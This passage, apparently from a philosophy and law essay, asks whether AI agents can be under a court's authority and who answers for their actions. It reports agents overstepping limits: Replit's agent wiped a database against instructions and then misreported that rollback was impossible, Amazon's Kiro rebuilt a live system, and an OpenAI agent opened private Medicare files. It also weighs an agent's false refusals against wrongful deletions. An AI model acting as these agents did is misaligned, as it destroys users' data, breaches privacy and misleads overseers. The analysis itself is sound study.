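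That would be useful, but we can do the same with lifts. A lift's owner may be liable if it falls below a safety standard, but nobody thinks the lift has failed in its duty. Darwall would presumably say that only the founder has a genuine duty here. This needn't trouble people who mainly want agents to behave lawfully. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, say that the term "law-following AI" refers, among other things, to a kind of technology, and developers can build it without deciding whether it has duties.

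Giving an agent duties without rights is harder to defend if the duties are supposed to be genuine. An agent that can't hold itself to any demand isn't wronged by this arrangement, but it has duties only in name. If the agent can hold itself to demands, its duties may be genuine, but on Darwall's view it would also have some standing to make demands of others, so lawmakers would need a reason to deny it the corresponding rights.

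Another question is which laws the agent should follow. *Law-Following AI 1*, an early statement of the idea, limits these laws to "some defined set of human-originating rules". A critic in the discussion of it objects that an AI system that did what people wanted would follow any obviously good law anyway. But people sometimes want different things. The company wants to delete the records and the tenants want it to keep them, so doing what people want can't settle the matter. The critic has a stronger point about bad laws. A human clerk might refuse to destroy evidence of a minister's crimes even if a statute required it, but an agent that followed every statute would destroy the evidence.

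Agents will also make mistakes about the law. Suppose the company gives its agent 1,000 instructions to delete something, and following ten of them would break a court order. If the agent catches nine of the ten and wrongly objects to 2% of the rest, it will refuse about 29 times and be right only nine times. This would be irritating, but a wrong refusal only delays the deletion while someone checks, whereas a wrong deletion may be permanent. Refusing seems sensible when the action is irreversible and someone is available to check, and less so when a mistake would be easy to undo.

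O'Keefe and colleagues call their proposal only a first step. European legislators have so far concentrated on the businesses that supply and use AI systems, and even there they have slowed down. Medsker and Virmani's *The accountability vacuum* (2026) reports that the European Union has postponed meaningful enforcement of its AI Act to 2027 and 2028 and withdrawn a separate directive on liability for harm done by AI.

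### Authority as control

Darwall's conditions matter less if authority doesn't depend on accountability. In the draft paper *Authority and Control*, Viehoff (2025) explains authority as the power to control other people's actions by mere say-so. Someone has de facto authority if their directives control what others do, and de jure authority if their directives control what others ought to do.

A directive controls a subject's action if the action reliably matches it, even when the subject would rather do something else, and matches it because of the directive. The directive needn't motivate the subject each time. In a large organisation, for example, people often comply with the law by running their plans past a lawyer who would stop anything illegal. The archive could have a separate program check every deletion against a list of court orders. The ruling would control what the agent does,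 even if the agent never took it into account. Viehoff allows de facto authority to work through a third party who accepts the directive and puts pressure on the subject, and the manager who installed the program might be such a third party.

However, he distinguishes authority from physical compulsion, which bypasses the subject's own judgement. A program that simply blocks deletions looks more like compulsion. In practice people may need both authority and compulsion. Medsker and Virmani describe a case from 2025 in which a user told Replit's coding agent not to touch live data. The agent wiped a database with records of more than 1,200 executives, then wrongly told the user that he couldn't restore it by rolling back the changes. Removing the agent's permission to alter the data would have controlled it where his instruction didn't, but that control would have been closer to compulsion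 than to authority.

Viehoff rejects Darwall's view that authority requires a second-personal claim on the subject, because he thinks parents have authority over their children without one. An agent that failed Darwall's conditions could therefore still be under a court's authority. But de jure authority requires the subject to have a reason to let the authority's directives control its actions. If the agent has no reasons at all, there is nothing it ought to do, even though the court can control what it does. The company would instead have a reason to make its agent controllable.

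This matters when a ruling is mistaken. Viehoff argues that the value of someone's having control is different from the value of what they order. When two people are in a dispute, it can be valuable for an impartial third party to decide it, even if she decides as one of them would have. Her control is less robust if each side follows only the decisions it thinks are correct. So even after the agent finds the repealed amendment, the company may have a reason to want it to keep the records and report what it has found.

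Hurd would ask what is valuable about the court's control when its ruling is plainly wrong. For a single archive, that control might have very little value. But if a thousand archives use the same agent, they may all come to the same conclusion about the statute on the same day. They all avoid a mistake if the agent is right, but if it is wrong, tenants everywhere lose their records before any court can correct the error. This risk is a better reason to build deference into the agent than any we have for asking one manager to defer.

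Viehoff accepts a drawback of the account. He thinks the dictator's young son has de jure authority over his father's ministers, because the son's orders settle what they ought to do, although this authority is morally objectionable. Having control therefore doesn't show that someone should have it. An agent that reliably followed every instruction from the manager's user account would also obey a thief who had her password.

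### Authority as the power to deter

Himma thinks that only directives backed by threats are authoritative, so he would say that control by say-so isn't enough. The threat has to be likely to deter enough disobedience for the authority to achieve its basic aims. He argues that authoritative directives always give people a reason to comply, and that reasons ultimately come from morality, self-interest or beauty. Since an authority can order people to do wicked things, morality can't always supply the reason, and beauty clearly doesn't. That leaves self-interest, and he thinks only a threat reliably gives people a self-interested reason to comply.

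The threat can be mild. A failing grade is enough for a teacher's authority. The subject needs little intelligence, just enough to connect disobedience with something unpleasant and try to avoid it. But Himma also requires the subject to feel that some outcomes are better than others, and he thinks a being without such feelings can only mimic valuing things. So it isn't enough for an artificial agent to predict that its developer will penalise it or shut it down. He also says that controlling someone's body through a chip in their brain would be like typing commands into a computer, and wouldn't be an exercise of authority.

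On this account, penalties in training don't give anyone authority over an agent that feels nothing, because they change its behavior without giving it anything to fear. If a court threatened to have the agent shut down unless it kept the records, the agent might keep them because it couldn't finish its work otherwise. Himma would still deny that the court had authority over it.

The threat of a fine has to work on people. A company doesn't feel a fine either, but its owners lose money and its manager may lose her job, so they have a reason to make sure the agent keeps the records. This is a plausible account of how courts will influence what agents do in practice. It also suggests that courts should fine whoever can change the agent, because the threat may achieve little if the archive pays but only the developer can fix the fault.

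Himma (2026), in *Practical Authority as Grounded in a Plausible Claim of Right*, adds that threats aren't sufficient for authority. Hostages usually obey their captors, but we wouldn't normally say the captors have authority over them. The subjects must also accept or acquiesce in a claim of right, which in a judge's case comes from legal rules and not from her expertise. Himma is explaining what it is to have authority in fact, not when that authority is justified. So even if an agent that treats court orders as binding does accept such a claim, as it might seem to, this wouldn't tell us whether it ought to keep the records.

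### Who answers in practice

Medsker and Virmani describe a 2024 case in which Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own mistake. A customer, Jake Moffatt, had relied on what the chatbot told him about bereavement fares, and the airline had refused to honour it. The tribunal rejected the argument and awarded Moffatt C$812, holding that companies are liable for all the information on their websites. If the defence had succeeded, he would have been left with a claim against a chatbot, which couldn't have paid him.

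It also matters which human answers for an agent. Medsker and Virmani report that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro responded to a software defect by deleting and rebuilding a live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that the engineer had no way to stop the agent once it had started. Whoever decided what an agent with those permissions could do without approval seems a better person to answer for the outage.

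In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In October, an OpenAI executive answered for the response at a parliamentary hearing.

Answering for a company's response to an incident is different from answering for what the agent did. People decide how the company responds, so an executive can give their reasons, admit that they were wrong and commit the company to acting differently. But there may be nobody who decided that the agent should open the files. The company can still be asked why it gave the agent the access it had, how it tested the agent, and who was supposed to be watching. If the agent can't hold itself to a demand, the people whose files it opened are entitled to answers to these questions, and they must direct their demand that it never happen again to the people who can change the agent.
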